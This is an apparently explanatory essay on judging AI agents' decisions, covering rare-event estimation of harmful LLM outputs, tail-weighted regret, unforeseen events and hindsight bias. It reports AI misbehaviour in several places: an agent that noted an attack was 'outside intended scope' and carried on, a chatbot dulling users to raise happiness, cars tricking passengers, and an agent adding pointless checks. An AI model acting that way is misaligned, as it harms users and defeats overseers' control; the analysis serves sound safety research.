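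A test that takes one answer per request can miss most of the harmful requests a model will sometimes comply with. When the researchers took one answer to each of 313 harmful requests, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B each complied with 1.6 percent. When they sampled 10,000 answers to each request, Llama gave at least one harmful answer to 74 percent of the requests and Qwen to 64 percent. The weighted method produced probability estimates similar to those from ordinary sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer samples, and 500 samples were enough to estimate probabilities of around one in 10,000. This comparison is weakest for events that rare, because 10,000 ordinary answers contain only one such event on average and often none. Harmless changes in wording could also shift the probability by several orders of magnitude, so an estimate for one version of a request may not apply to another.

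In *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026) estimate the probability of a rare event by retraining a copy of the model to produce it more often. They tested this on events whose true probabilities they could calculate precisely, such as the small model GPT-2 using a particular unlikely token (a word or part of a word) in a 50-token text. For probabilities between 10⁻⁸ and 10⁻⁷, 95 percent of estimates fell within a factor of ten of the truth with about 1,100 samples, whereas plain sampling would have needed about 92 million.

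Each retrained copy takes 38,400 sampled texts to produce, so retraining is worthwhile only for very rare events. Including retraining, the method was about 950 times more efficient than plain sampling for the events just described. But it was about 59 times less efficient for three common words appearing in a given order, which had a probability of 0.0026, even though it needed only 96 samples after retraining, compared with 1,156 for plain sampling.

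The retrained copy may also learn one way of producing the event and neglect the rest, like the tester who simulated only spikes. Yang and colleagues monitor how uneven the weights are, but they acknowledge that they cannot detect routes to failure that the samples have missed from the observed weights. Their accuracy figures are only for words. Estimates for disasters cannot be checked in the same way, because no one has an exact probability for an event such as an agent deleting a database.

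*Staged sampling* breaks a rare event into a series of more common ones. To estimate a probability of about one in 100,000, a tester might draw 20,000 runs, keep the 10% that came closest to failure, generate new runs similar to those, and repeat. Each stage keeps one run in ten, so five stages reach one in 100,000. This takes about 100,000 runs in total, while plain sampling would need about 10 million, according to *SCARCE* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2026).

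The tester has to be able to measure how close a run came to failure. This is easy for a server that gradually overloads, but, as Yang and colleagues point out, there may be no natural scale for whether an agent deletes important data. Wang and colleagues learn the scale from labelled examples of failures and successes. In a test on misread handwritten digits, the average error was 400 to 500 times smaller than with the traditional version, which consistently overestimated the failure rate. The scale that worked best for digits did worse on attempts to trick a language model into breaking its rules. Another scale came within 2.6 percent of the reference figures on average, but those figures were themselves uncertain by about 28 percent, so the test can't show that the method is that accurate.

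Other methods change how the text develops. In *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models*, Dorman, Gillman and colleagues (2026) study how often a model trained on children's stories writes something very hard to read. They repeatedly rewrite the end of a story and tend to keep the versions that are harder to read. When Yang and colleagues tried this method on their own events, it was accurate for moderately rare ones but found no examples of events with a probability below about 10⁻⁵. *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (2026) proposes sampling more from promising half-finished answers, which requires no retraining. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) describes a search of the model's internal activity instead of its text.

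Similar methods help to train robots. *Policy-Level Recursive Self-Improvement for Embodied AI with a Criticality World Model* (He, Tian and colleagues, 2026) uses a learned risk score to choose the terrain, forces and starting positions in which a robot is most likely to fail, then reweights the selected cases to approximate their normal frequencies. The systems it describes reduced failure rates by 59 to 67 percent in walking and object-handling tasks. But reweighting cannot add situations that the risk score never selected, and concentrating on rare cases can harm ordinary performance. The paper also compares two training sets of equal size in a simplified classification test. The set with more varied rare cases raised accuracy on unfamiliar rare cases from 45 to 77 percent, but it contained fewer kinds of ordinary case, and accuracy on ordinary cases fell from 92 to 71 percent.

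### Reading near misses

Staged sampling uses near misses as evidence of danger. In a record that contains only outcomes, near misses appear as successes, so each one makes the system look slightly safer.

The traffic example shows how much this matters. Let a near miss be a deployment that meets a spike and survives it. Suppose the judge is unsure both how often spikes occur, with a prior of Beta(1, 99), and how often they cause outages, with a prior of Beta(1, 9). One more deployment then changes the estimates as follows:

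| Result of the deployment | Rate of spikes | Outages per spike | Estimated outage rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the deployment | 0.010 | 0.10 | 0.0010 |
| No spike, no outage | 0.0099 | 0.10 | 0.00099 |
| Spike, no outage | 0.020 | 0.09 | 0.0018 |
| Spike and outage | 0.020 | 0.18 | 0.0036 |

The near miss nearly doubles the estimated outage rate, although nothing went wrong. A near miss can also lower the estimate, because it is evidence that the system copes with danger better than the judge thought, as well as evidence that danger arises more often. For example, the judge might already know that exactly 1 percent of deployments meet a spike but have almost no idea whether the site can survive one, with a prior of Beta(0.1, 0.9) on the chance that a spike causes an outage. A near miss then halves the estimated outage rate to 0.0005.

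Developers differ in how they treat near misses. In robotics, He and colleagues train their risk score mostly on how each attempt ended, so a robot that almost drops an object but recovers would normally count as a success. They also describe earlier work by Feng and colleagues on self-driving cars, which picks out near misses and avoidable crashes and uses simulation to explore how events could have gone differently.

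Yang and colleagues use near misses most precisely when they calculate the true probabilities for their tests. At every step, a language model assigns some probability to the rare token, even if it then writes something else. Adding up these probabilities until the token first appears, or until the text ends, gives an unbiased estimate of the true probability from every text, including those in which the token never appears. For the rarest GPT-2 events, the standard error was below 1 percent. This method works because the exact probability is available at each step. A log of website deployments doesn't include such probabilities, so someone has to estimate how close each deployment came to causing an outage.

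### Many small losses or one large one

Even with an accurate failure rate, average regret does not show what kind of mistake an agent is making. Suppose the outage loss is 10,000 again, and a second agent always deploys slowly but adds so many pointless checks that each deployment is worth −0.01 instead of 5. Its decision-time regret is 5.01 per deployment, the same as that of an agent that always deploys fast and will occasionally take the site down.

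If −10,000 covers everything that makes an outage bad, the two agents are equally bad and the average leaves nothing out. But people find it hard to assign a number to how bad a disaster is, and anyone improving these agents will want to know which one is dangerous.

*Tail-weighted regret* addresses this by comparing the options' worst results. A common measure is *conditional value at risk* (CVaR), the average result in a chosen worst fraction of cases. The worst 1 percent of fast deployments consists of the 0.1 percent that cause outages and another 0.9 percent that gain 10, so its average is (0.001 × −10,000 + 0.009 × 10) / 0.01 = −991.

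| | Average value | Average of the worst 1 percent | Tail-weighted regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 5 | 5 | 0 |
| Slow with pointless checks | −0.01 | −0.01 | 5.01 |
| Fast | −0.01 | −991 | 996 |

The measure separates the two agents clearly, but it can reject a good choice. With the original loss of 1,000, the fast option has the higher expected value, but the worst 1 percent of its outcomes average −91. The slow option has the better CVaR unless the judge averages over at least the worst 20 percent of outcomes. If the utilities are right, giving extra weight to the worst outcomes counts the badness of an outage twice. Tail-weighted regret is therefore more useful as a warning about where an agent's losses lie than as a replacement for expected value.

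Regret under CVaR is also harder to reduce by learning from data. *Beyond Expected Profit* (Besbes and Rieger, 2026) studies a newsvendor who uses n past observations of demand to decide how much to order. It measures ex ante regret against an oracle that knows the true odds. If the newsvendor cares about average profit, the worst-case regret of the best learning rule shrinks in proportion to n^(−1/2). Under CVaR it shrinks in proportion to n^(−1/4), so cutting it to a tenth takes 10,000 times as much data instead of 100 times.

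Under CVaR, the obvious rule of ordering whatever would have been best for the past observations can fail, however much data it has. Besbes and Rieger construct a case in which small differences in the data keep switching the rule between two extreme orders. Each order is optimal on its own, but the rule's regret never falls to zero.

This can happen because switching between two equally risky options may be riskier than sticking to either. Suppose one option always loses 5, and another loses 10 a quarter of the time and otherwise nothing. For each option, the worst half of outcomes averages a loss of 5. If a coin toss decides between them, the worst half consists of all the losses of 10 and some of the losses of 5, and its average loss is 6.25. A judge who examined each order separately would find no regret. Besbes and Rieger count the extra risk because they have in mind a company that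 applies the same learning rule to many products or locations.

A developer can train an agent to reduce both average loss and extreme risk. Lam and Meesena minimise f + γp, where f is the average loss, p measures extreme risk (for example, the probability of a disaster) and γ is a weight. An agent can nearly always avoid a disaster by being extremely cautious, so the weight has to balance safety against usefulness. Lam and Meesena argue that it should be roughly one divided by the extreme risk at the best solution. A weight that large makes the problem very sensitive to small changes in policy, so standard training methods may move too slowly or overshoot. They show that training works much better if it starts from a policy whose extreme risk is already low and uses an efficient method of rare-event sampling.

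### Measuring catastrophe against a baseline

An agent can have a large regret without having done any harm. If it achieves 20 where the best possible result is 100, its regret is 80, but it has still helped if the result without it would have been 10. Another agent that achieves −50 where the best possible result is 20 has a regret of only 70, but it has done a great deal of harm if the result without it would also have been 10.

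*A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) therefore replaces the best possible result with two other reference points. One is the *baseline value*, V_B, which is the expected value if nobody deploys the agent. Performance below this is harmful but not necessarily catastrophic, since a robot that knocks over a vase also falls below it.

The other reference point, the *orthogonal value*, V_O, is what people could expect if the world developed independently of their preferences. Formally, it is the expected value of a sequence of states that is independent of those preferences and has the shortest possible description as a computer program. In the building game Minecraft, for example, the sequence might fill the whole world with random blocks or with air, destroying the player's city. Marklund and colleagues prefer this to the worst possible result because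 the usual worry about AI is that a system will destroy what people value while pursuing something else, not that it will try to do as much harm as it can.

An agent's performance V is catastrophic to degree η, a number between 0 and 1, if

V ≤ V_B − η(V_B − V_O)

In other words, the agent has undone at least a share η of the difference between the two reference points. In a simple grid world that Marklund and colleagues analyse, V_B is about 7.8 and V_O is 0, so a performance of 3.9 is catastrophic to degree 0.5. The definition makes sense only if the baseline, V_B, is higher than the orthogonal value, V_O. Marklund and colleagues expect this in realistic cases because people have already shaped the world to suit themselves, but they support the claim with examples and informal arguments, not a general proof.

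The expected values reflect the designer's uncertainty, not the agent's. Marklund and colleagues reason that any beliefs the designer builds into an agent are part of what the judge is assessing, so they can't also serve as the standard. Using the designer's uncertainty keeps an agent with absurd beliefs from earning a perfect score.

The definition does not solve the problem of rare disasters, because V is an average. Suppose not deploying is worth 0, and use the loss of 10,000 as the orthogonal value. An agent that always deploys fast destroys everything of value once in every 1,000 deployments, but its expected value is −0.01, so it is catastrophic only to degree 0.000001. To reach degree 0.5, it would have to destroy everything of value in about half of its deployments.

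A judge could apply the same scale to the worst 1 percent of deployments, whose average of −991 gives a degree of about 0.1. The judge could also report how often a single deployment falls below a chosen threshold. Both figures depend on the estimated outage rate, and neither can include a disaster that the model leaves out.

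## Events that the model did not contain

A disaster can be missing from a model because nobody checked for it, or because nobody could have known what to check for. Either way, it has no probability in the model and doesn't affect the agent's expected values.

In the deployment example, the agent considers only two results, either the change works or it takes the site down. Suppose the new code also has a fault that overwrites customers' saved orders, which the agent has not considered. The site stays up, but a fast deployment damages every customer's records before anyone notices, and loses 495. A slow deployment exposes the fault while it affects only a few users, and still gains 5.

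### Foreseen, discoverable and indescribable events

An outage is a *foreseen* event, because the agent's model contains it, though with a low probability. The overwriting is unforeseen. It is *discoverable* if reasonable inquiry would have added it to the model, for instance if the database manual warns about it but the agent did not read the manual. It is *indescribable* if it comes from a kind of fault that no engineer had yet thought of. The agent's model is the same in both cases, so to tell them apart a judge has to work out what an inquiry would have found at the time.

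*Reverse Bayesianism* (Karni and Vierø 2010) gives historical examples. Before the voyages to the New World, Europeans knew that sex could transmit diseases, but they could not have listed syphilis among those diseases. French doctors in Panama stood the legs of hospital beds in bowls of water to keep ants away, and mosquitoes that carried yellow fever bred in the bowls. The doctors knew about the water and the fever but did not know that one led to the other. An unknown link between two known things is easier to discover than a new disease, though this may not have been true for a doctor in Panama at the time.

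Many omissions are more ordinary. A later paper, *Awareness of Unawareness* (Karni and Vierø, 2014), mentions travellers and patients who overlook a possible result of their choice through lack of imagination or attention. An event can also come as a surprise when the world hasn't changed. *A Black Swan Hypothesis* (Lee, Park and colleagues, 2024) studies events that people wrongly think impossible, although their small probability has stayed the same.

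Some people argue that no model could be complete. In *An ontological investigation of unimaginable events*, Santoli and Siebenbrunner (2018) try to prove this from two assumptions. The first is that some event occurs that is so bad nobody can imagine a worse one. The second is that for every event that occurs, a worse one also occurs. Together, these imply that something unimaginable occurs. But the second assumption requires an endless series of ever greater disasters, which is harder to believe than the conclusion.

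### Why the averages no longer agree

Average hindsight regret exceeds decision-time regret by the value of information, according to the earlier identity. This holds only if we calculate the average with the agent's own model, which gives no weight to an event it does not contain.

Suppose the fault is present in 1 percent of changes of this kind, and the agent's odds are right for the other 99 percent.

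| | Fast | Slow |
|---|---|---|
| Decision-time regret, by the agent's model | 0 | 3.99 |
| Average realised-outcome regret, by the agent's model | 1.005 | 4.995 |
| Average realised-outcome regret, in fact | 5.995 | 4.945 |

Each fast deployment that overwrites the orders has a hindsight regret of 500 and a decision-time regret of zero. Average hindsight regret is about 5 higher than the agent's model predicts. The difference can't be counted as the value of information under that model, because the model assigns the fault zero probability, which makes information about it worth nothing.

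A judge who knows the true rates can restore the identity by using them throughout, as with the agent that believed the wrong outage rate. But an agent whose rate is too low can raise it as outages happen, whereas Bayesian updating can't raise a probability of zero, because it multiplies the old probability by a factor that depends on the evidence. Adding the event to the model with probability zero doesn't help, since, as Lee and colleagues point out, such a state has no influence on decisions.

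### Reserving probability for the unknown

One response is to add a *catch-all event*, "something I have not thought of", to the model and give it a probability in advance. The agent then needs to know how good each option would be if that event occurred.

Bordley (1993), in *A Bayesian Variant of Shafer's Commonalities for Modelling Unforeseen Events*, notes that analysts commonly assume every option would be equally good if an unforeseen event occurred. Under that assumption, the catch-all doesn't affect the choice. If the agent reserves 1 percent for it, the fast route's advantage shrinks from 3.99 to about 3.95, and the fast route remains better, as it would with any reserve below 100 percent.

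If the routes would not be equally good when something unforeseen happens, the reserve can determine which one is better. With 1 percent reserved, slow becomes the better route if it would do at least 396 better than fast in that case. With 0.1 percent reserved, the gap would have to be about 3,990. The agent has to guess both the probability and the gap, and the choice depends mainly on their product.

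Bordley proposes estimating the gap from foreseen events that resemble the unforeseen one. The analyst ranks the relevant features by importance and looks for foreseen events that share all of them with the unforeseen event. If there are none, the analyst drops the least important feature and tries again. If several events match, the analyst averages their utilities. This in effect raises the probabilities of foreseen events to allow for unforeseen ones with similar consequences.

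The overwriting fault resembles a working change in that the site stays up, and an outage in that customers suffer.

| Feature that decides the match | Foreseen result that matches | Assumed value of fast if the fault occurs | Expected value of fast with 1 percent reserved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whether the site stays up | Change works | 10 | 9.00 |
| Whether customers suffer | Outage | −1,000 | −1.10 |
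| Whether all users get the change at once | Both | −495 | 3.95 |

The slow route is worth 5 in every row, so the fast route is better only in the first. The last row happens to give the true loss, but the agent can't know this. In its model, customers suffer exactly when the site goes down, so the agent can't tell from the foreseen results which of the two features matters more. If an event resembles nothing foreseen, Bordley goes back to assuming that all options are equally good, so the strangest events drop out of the calculation again.

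Karni and Vierø's later paper treats the unknown as a possible consequence called "none of the above". With two options and two known consequences, there are four fully describable states of the world, and adding "none of the above" makes nine. The probability of the unknown and its utility both come from the person's preferences. The utility is low for someone who fears the unknown and high for someone excited by it. This may describe people well, but it gives a judge little help in evaluating a decision, because a fearful agent that deploys slowly and an excited one that deploys fast can both have a decision-time regret of zero.

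Philosophers also disagree about whether a catch-all such as "everything else" makes sense. In *Belief Revision for Growing Awareness*, Steele and Stefánsson object that the phrase has a definite meaning only relative to a complete set of possibilities, which the agent lacks. They accept that people can have beliefs about vague propositions, but doubt that rationality requires a belief about this one. In *The Nature of Awareness Growth*, de Canson replies that catch-alls are not defective and that becoming aware of something means drawing finer distinctions among possibilities the agent already had.

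For a developer, a track record may be more useful than either argument. Steele and Stefánsson mention work by the economists Grant and Quiggin, who base the probability of the catch-all on how often the agent has been surprised before. If 6 of the last 600 deployments failed in ways that were not on anyone's list, 1 percent is a reasonable probability to reserve for such a failure in the next deployment. But this only estimates how often surprises happen, and the next surprise may be much worse than the last six.

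### Adding an event once someone thinks of it

Karni and Vierø's earlier paper addresses what to do when a new possibility comes to light. Under their rule, *reverse Bayesianism*, the new event takes its probability from the old ones in proportion, so the old events keep their relative probabilities. For any two events E and F in the old model,

π₁(E) / π₁(F) = π₀(E) / π₀(F)

where π₀ and π₁ are the probabilities before and after. If the agent learns of the overwriting fault and gives it a probability of 0.01, the probability that the change works falls from 0.999 to 0.98901 and that of an outage from 0.001 to 0.00099. The first is still 999 times the second. Ordinary Bayesian updating rules events out and shares their probability among the rest in proportion, and this rule does the reverse.

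Karni and Vierø derive the rule from assumptions about preferences. The main one is that learning of a new consequence does not change how a person ranks options that differ only in situations the person already knew about. They acknowledge that the rule doesn't determine the probability of the new event, but reply that ordinary Bayesian theory likewise doesn't determine the probabilities a person starts with.

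That is a fair defence of the theory, but a judge still needs the missing number, which is the probability of the fault. The fast route is better if that probability is below about 0.8 percent, and the slow route is better if it is above. A judge who settles on 0.5 percent finds no updated-model regret for choosing the fast route, while one who settles on 2 percent finds a regret of 6.09. Both judges have followed the rule, and both may have chosen the probability after seeing the damage.

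The part the rule does settle is also open to doubt. Steele and Stefánsson imagine someone who sees their partner enter their best friend's house after claiming to be working late, and who concludes that the two are having an affair. Another friend then suggests that the pair may be planning a surprise birthday party. This new possibility makes an affair less likely relative to an innocent friendship, although both the affair and the friendship were already in the model. Similarly, an agent that learns its change can overwrite orders also learns that the change writes to the database, which may make an outage more likely relative to a clean deployment.

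A defender could say that the agent first becomes aware of a possibility, which leaves the old ratios unchanged, and then updates on evidence in the usual way. Steele and Stefánsson reject this as artificial, because nothing in their stories corresponds to a separate second step. Others find the separation useful. *Unforeseen Evidence* (2019) presents a model in which later beliefs combine wider awareness with ordinary updating, so the observed ratios can change even if the person follows the rule. Roussos also uses two stages in *Awareness revision and belief extension* (2024), but in his account the agent first revises its set of possibilities and then assigns probabilities to them. He developed this in response to counterexamples by Mahtani, who argues that a model of growing awareness should include people's dispositions towards propositions they have not yet considered.

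The rule seems safest when a new possibility has no bearing on the old ones. *Predicting the Unpredictable under Subjective Expected Utility* (2024) applies it to someone who draws objects one at a time and sometimes finds a new kind. Finding one leaves the relative likelihoods of the familiar kinds unchanged. Incidents are rarely this simple, because people usually become aware of a fault by seeing it happen, so they learn that it is possible and get strong evidence for it at the same time.

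### Excusing harm outside the model

In *On the Ethics of Building AI in a Responsible Manner*, Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2020) exclude much unforeseen harm by definition. They start from the concern that an AI system may cause a catastrophe its designers did not want by maximising the reward they specified. They argue that if every such catastrophe counts against the system, all technology is unsafe, because any invention may have terrible effects later. For example, combustion engines contributed to climate change, but no one would call that a problem of AI.

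They therefore distinguish *strategic* misalignment, in which a system changes the world while it is learning in order to increase its reward, from *agnostic* misalignment, in which harm follows later as a side effect. For example, self-driving cars that learn on real roads might learn to get the highest reward by tricking their passengers into getting out, locking the doors and driving smoothly at the legal speed, which would be strategic misalignment. If the cars worked as intended but put professional drivers out of work, and unrest followed, the misalignment would be agnostic.

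The formal version uses a *buffered environment*, in effect a simulator with its own, usually simpler, set of states. A *verifier* labels each simulated history as acceptable or not. A learner is non-strategic to degree δ if it learns in the simulator and its final policy produces acceptable histories there with probability at least 1 − δ. Real-world harm that the simulator does not represent counts as a butterfly effect or as misuse.

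Their first theorem is that learning from a fixed set of data, as image classifiers do, is non-strategic. In the buffered environment they construct for the proof, the states are the examples and their correct labels, and the learner's answers don't affect which example comes next. The verifier sees the states but not the answers, so if the data are acceptable, every policy is acceptable. This proves very little about safety, because a medical classifier that missed every tumour would also pass.

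The second theorem concerns agents that learn by trial and error in a simulator. It assumes that a human can correctly judge any simulated history. If the human examines at least log(1/ν)/δ random histories and finds them all acceptable, the policy is acceptable to degree δ with confidence 1 − ν. For 95 percent confidence, about 3/δ histories are enough, which is the same bound as for a clean record of deployments.

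Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues doubt that the human can always do this. They imagine a chatbot whose goal is to make people happy. It discovers that people are happier when they are less intelligent, and gradually makes them less intelligent. If the simulator does not explicitly track intelligence, someone who reads the histories sees only happy users. They call this "the matrix problem", after the film, and leave it to future work. They expect the assumption to hold only in narrow applications, if at all, and consider it categorically unsafe to let agents learn by trial and error in the real world.

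Another problem with the definition is that developers can avoid blame by building a narrow model. A developer whose simulator tracks whether the site is up, but not what happens to customers' orders, could train and validate an agent that overwrites the orders. Under the definition, the harm would be agnostic. If the developer added the orders to the simulator, the same agent would count as misaligned. The less a simulator represents, the fewer harms can count against its developer, and every agent would pass in a simulator with no bad states.

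The distinction also treats events that the simulator's builder could have discovered the same as events that could not be described, because it depends only on what the simulator contains. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues even predict one event that the simulator leaves out, unrest among drivers who lose their jobs. They could reply that they are defining a problem specific to AI, not deciding who is to blame, and they accept that agnostic harm can be catastrophic. But they also describe agnostic systems as "safe", which a developer might reasonably take as permission to deploy them.

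### Investigation as an earlier decision

A better way to handle a narrow model is to judge the choice to rely on it. How much to investigate before acting is a decision, and a judge can assess it by the information available at the time. The agent may have no decision-time regret for deploying fast, given its model, but considerable regret for settling on that model.

Suppose reading the database manual reduces the payoff by 2 and has a 1 percent chance of revealing the overwriting fault. If it does, the agent deploys slowly and gains 5 instead of losing 495, an improvement of 500. The expected net gain from reading the manual is 0.01 × 500 − 2 = 3.

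| Policy | Expected value | Decision-time regret |
|---|---|---|
| Deploy fast without checking | 3.95 | 3.00 |
| Deploy slowly without checking | 5.00 | 1.95 |
| Check first, then choose | 6.95 | 0 |

An agent that skips the check and deploys fast has a regret of 3 whether or not the fault is present. It should have checked, even though it would have found nothing in 99 cases out of 100. Deploying slowly is a partial substitute for checking, because it protects the agent but doesn't reveal what the danger is.

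This calculation requires the chance that the check reveals something, but a rough estimate is often enough. Here, checking is best if that chance is between 0.4 percent and about 50 percent. Below that range the agent should deploy fast without checking, and above it the agent should skip the check, which saves the 2, and deploy slowly.

The judge needs an estimate that the evidence supported, such as one based on how often earlier checks of this kind found a problem. The agent's own beliefs can't supply it, because an agent that is certain its model is complete expects the check to find nothing, and so expects to save 2 by skipping it.

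Whoever builds the model has more reason to check than an agent in a single run does, so a developer needs a better excuse for a narrow simulator than an agent needs for a narrow model. If a developer supplies the same agent to 1,000 companies, which would all deploy the faulty change at once, a single inquiry could prevent 1,000 losses of 500. That inquiry would be worth 2 if it had more than a 0.0004 percent chance of revealing the fault.

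This duty has limits. The one manual that mentioned the fault is easy to identify after an incident, but if the agent had 100 manuals to choose from and no idea which was relevant, reading any one of them would have had a 0.01 percent chance of success. That is worth 0.05, far less than the cost of 2, so the agent would have been right to read none of them. Estimating the value of an inquiry also takes inquiry, and the agent can't keep doing that forever. In practice, somebody has to decide which checks are compulsory, as the framework for AI advisers does by fixing the required questions in advance.

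The argument fails for an indescribable event. No manual mentions such an event, so skipping the manual can't be the mistake. The agent can still take general precautions, such as keeping backups or deploying slowly, but it can decide how extensive they should be only by guessing the probability and size of an unknown loss. It is then relying on the catch-all and its arbitrary inputs again.

### Inferring misalignment from outcomes

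Großmann (2026), in *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient*, argues that outcomes alone can't show that an AI system is misaligned. An aligned system may do harm by accident, and a misaligned one may happen to do none. People also can't observe intentions directly, so after a disaster they can nearly always say they didn't intend it. "Misalignment" then becomes a name for any failure, and no one can test whether a system is misaligned.

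Großmann imagines an AI system that invented the Transformer, the design behind today's language models, in the year 2000. The invention would have been aligned by the knowledge and intentions of the time. If Transformers later did severe harm, anyone judging by results would have to call the system misaligned, and that verdict could change again with every later effect. He compares this with negligence law, under which people are judged by what they could have known when they acted, and concludes that evaluators should assess alignment against a target fixed in advance.

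Judges can often find evidence that doesn't depend on the outcome. Großmann cites an investigation by METR, which evaluates AI systems, into an attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. One agent wrote that the attack was "outside intended scope" and then carried on. That would have been evidence of misalignment even if the attack had failed.

A critic could accept all this and still object that outcomes are evidence, though not proof. Suppose one agent in 1,000 is misaligned, and that misaligned agents delete important data in 10 percent of runs while aligned ones do so in 0.1 percent. One deletion raises the probability that an agent is misaligned from 0.1 percent to about 9 percent, and three deletions in three independent runs raise it to 99.9 percent. The objection applies only to harm that misaligned agents are more likely to cause. If both kinds of agent were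 equally likely to cause an event that the model did not contain, the event would not change the probability of misalignment.

The critic could also question the target. If a developer specifies only that the agent must keep the site up, an agent that overwrites every customer's orders has met the target, and the narrow model again excuses the developer who built it. Negligence law is stricter because, by Großmann's own account, it considers what was knowable at the time. A warning in the database manual was knowable whether or not the developer wrote it into the target.

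## How knowing the outcome changes judges and learners

A negligence case usually reaches a jury only because something went wrong, so the jurors know how the decision turned out before they judge it. Psychologists have identified two ways this knowledge distorts such judgements. *Hindsight bias* is the tendency to believe, after learning what happened, that it was more predictable than it was. *Outcome bias* is the tendency to rate a decision by its result, even when knowing exactly what information the decision-maker had.

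Suppose an AI agent chooses a fast deployment with a one-in-1,000 chance of an outage, and the site goes down. A judge with hindsight bias decides that the chance must have been more like one in 100, which would make deploying fast a mistake. A judge with outcome bias accepts that the chance was one in 1,000 but still rates the agent lower because of the outage. If the agent had recorded the odds before it acted, the first judge could use the record to correct the estimate, but the second judge's bias would remain because that judge already accepts the odds.

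### Experiments with people

In *Hindsight ≠ foresight* (1975), the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff gave people descriptions of events and asked how likely various outcomes had been. He first told some of them that a particular outcome had happened. They rated that outcome as more likely than the others did, whether or not the report was true. The report also changed which facts in the description they considered relevant. When Fischhoff asked what they or other people would have said without the report, they overestimated how much anyone could have foreseen. They were largely unaware that the report had influenced them.

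In a later experiment, reported in *Pragmatic, constructive, and reconstructive memory influences on the hindsight bias*, people gave the actual outcome an average probability of 60.7 percent under hindsight instructions and 49.5 percent under foresight instructions. When those who had started with the hindsight instructions then received the foresight instructions, their average fell from 58.9 to 49.2 percent, although they already knew the outcome. Some people can apparently set an outcome aside if asked in the right way.

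Baron and Hershey (1988), in *Outcome Bias in Decision Evaluation*, tested whether knowing the outcome affects how people judge a decision even when everyone agrees on the probabilities. They asked 20 students to rate the quality of the thinking behind 15 medical decisions, from −3 (incorrect and inexcusable) to 3 (clearly correct). In one case, a 55-year-old man has chest pain. A bypass operation would relieve it and raise his life expectancy from 65 to 70, but 8 percent of patients die from the operation. His physician decides to operate. The students rated this decision 0.85 on average when told the operation succeeded and −0.05 when told the man died.

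Across all matched pairs of cases, a good result raised the rating by 0.70. Baron and Hershey asked the last eight students whether outcomes should have counted. Seven said no and one was unsure, but those seven showed the bias too. Four of the eight thought they had ignored the outcomes, and all four had rated the successes higher on average.

Baron and Hershey's experiment had only twenty students. Aiyer, Kam and colleagues (2023) repeated it with 692 people in *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality* and still found the effect. They also dropped the original design, in which each student rated both versions of a case. Baron and Hershey had warned that this design could shrink the effect, because students remembered their earlier answers and repeated them.

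A student might reasonably suspect that a physician knows more than the description includes, in which case a death would be evidence of a bad decision. Baron and Hershey therefore ran another experiment with simple gambles, and told the students that a fair roulette wheel settled each one. In one set of cases, a man chooses between $200 for certain and an 80 percent chance of $300. He learns how the gamble came out whether he takes it or not. The students rated his decision from −30 to 30:

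| Choice | Result of the gamble | Realised-outcome regret | Average rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gamble | $300 | $0 | 7.5 |
| Gamble | Nothing | $200 | −6.5 |
| Sure $200 | $300 | $100 | 9.3 |
| Sure $200 | Nothing | $0 | 15.1 |

For each choice, the students gave a lower rating when the man could have done better, even when he took the sure $200 and the gamble had no effect on what he received. Their ratings depended on what he had missed as well as what he got.

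Baron and Hershey thought an outcome might draw attention to the arguments on one side, as a death in surgery draws attention to its risk. They tested this by asking 41 other students how important various arguments were. The outcome changed the answers when a physician had decided on surgery, but not when the patient had decided or when the decision was about a diagnostic test. The students showed outcome bias in all three situations, so attention can't fully explain the bias.

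### A flood in court

Kamin and Rachlinski (1995), in *Ex Post ≠ Ex Ante*, tested whether people would hold a city to a higher standard after an accident than before it. In their scenario, a city has built a drawbridge and must decide whether to pay an operator through the winter, when the river is normally frozen and no boats need to pass. If ice or debris lodges under the bridge, the river could flood, and an operator could prevent this by raising the bridge. The operator costs $100,000 a year and a flood would cost $1,000,000, so hiring one is worth the money if the annual chance of a preventable flood is above 10 percent.

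Seventy-six students listened to about 30 minutes of recorded testimony, which was nearly the same for everyone. One group heard it as a planning meeting and decided whether the city should hire an operator. The others heard it as a trial held after the city had not hired one and a flood had damaged a bakery, and they decided whether the city was liable. The judge told them to use the probability of a flood "given the information available at the time". The judge also warned some of them about hindsight and asked them to imagine how events could have turned out differently.

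| Group | Thought the city should hire, or should have hired, an operator |
|---|---|
| Before the flood | 6 of 25 (24 percent) |
| After the flood | 15 of 26 (58 percent) |
| After the flood, with the warning | 14 of 25 (56 percent) |

Most people who judged the case after the flood found the choice negligent, though three quarters of the planning group would have made the same one. The warning made almost no difference. Kamin and Rachlinski point out that the techniques that worked in earlier studies made people state reasons why something else might have happened, whereas their students only had to think about such reasons.

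The students at the trial also gave higher estimates of the chance of a flood, which suggests hindsight bias. But among people who reached the same verdict, estimates made before and after the flood differed little. Those who favoured the precaution put the chance at about 16 percent before the flood and 18 percent after it, and the others put it at about 7 percent in both cases. Some students may have decided that the city was to blame and then chosen a number above 10 percent to match. If so, the cause was at least partly outcome bias. Kamin and Rachlinski prefer the explanation that people first decided whether the chance was above 10 percent, but they acknowledge that their data can't rule out that the verdict came first.

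Palo Alto University's *Negligence Judgments by Judges Biased by Hindsight* offers clearer evidence of hindsight bias. In the study, judges who knew that harm had occurred thought it had been more foreseeable, which explained why they were more likely to find negligence.

Raising the estimate after a flood isn't always a mistake. A student who first estimated the chance of a flood at 7 percent, based on the equivalent of fewer than 30 winters of evidence, would be right to raise it above 10 percent after one more winter with a flood. The city should use the new estimate to decide what to do next winter, but it shouldn't be used to judge the decision made for the last one.

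### Language models as judges

If a developer uses a language model to judge an agent's finished runs, the model's own susceptibility to hindsight matters. Jhang (2026), in *Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments*, measures this with 90 everyday situations, each with two possible results. The models estimated the probability of a result in four ways:

- as a forecast, without knowing what happened
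- after learning what happened, with an instruction to set it aside and predict from the situation alone
- after learning what happened, with the same request for a prediction but no instruction to set the result aside
- after learning what happened, with the original question repeated, so that the right answer was 100 percent.

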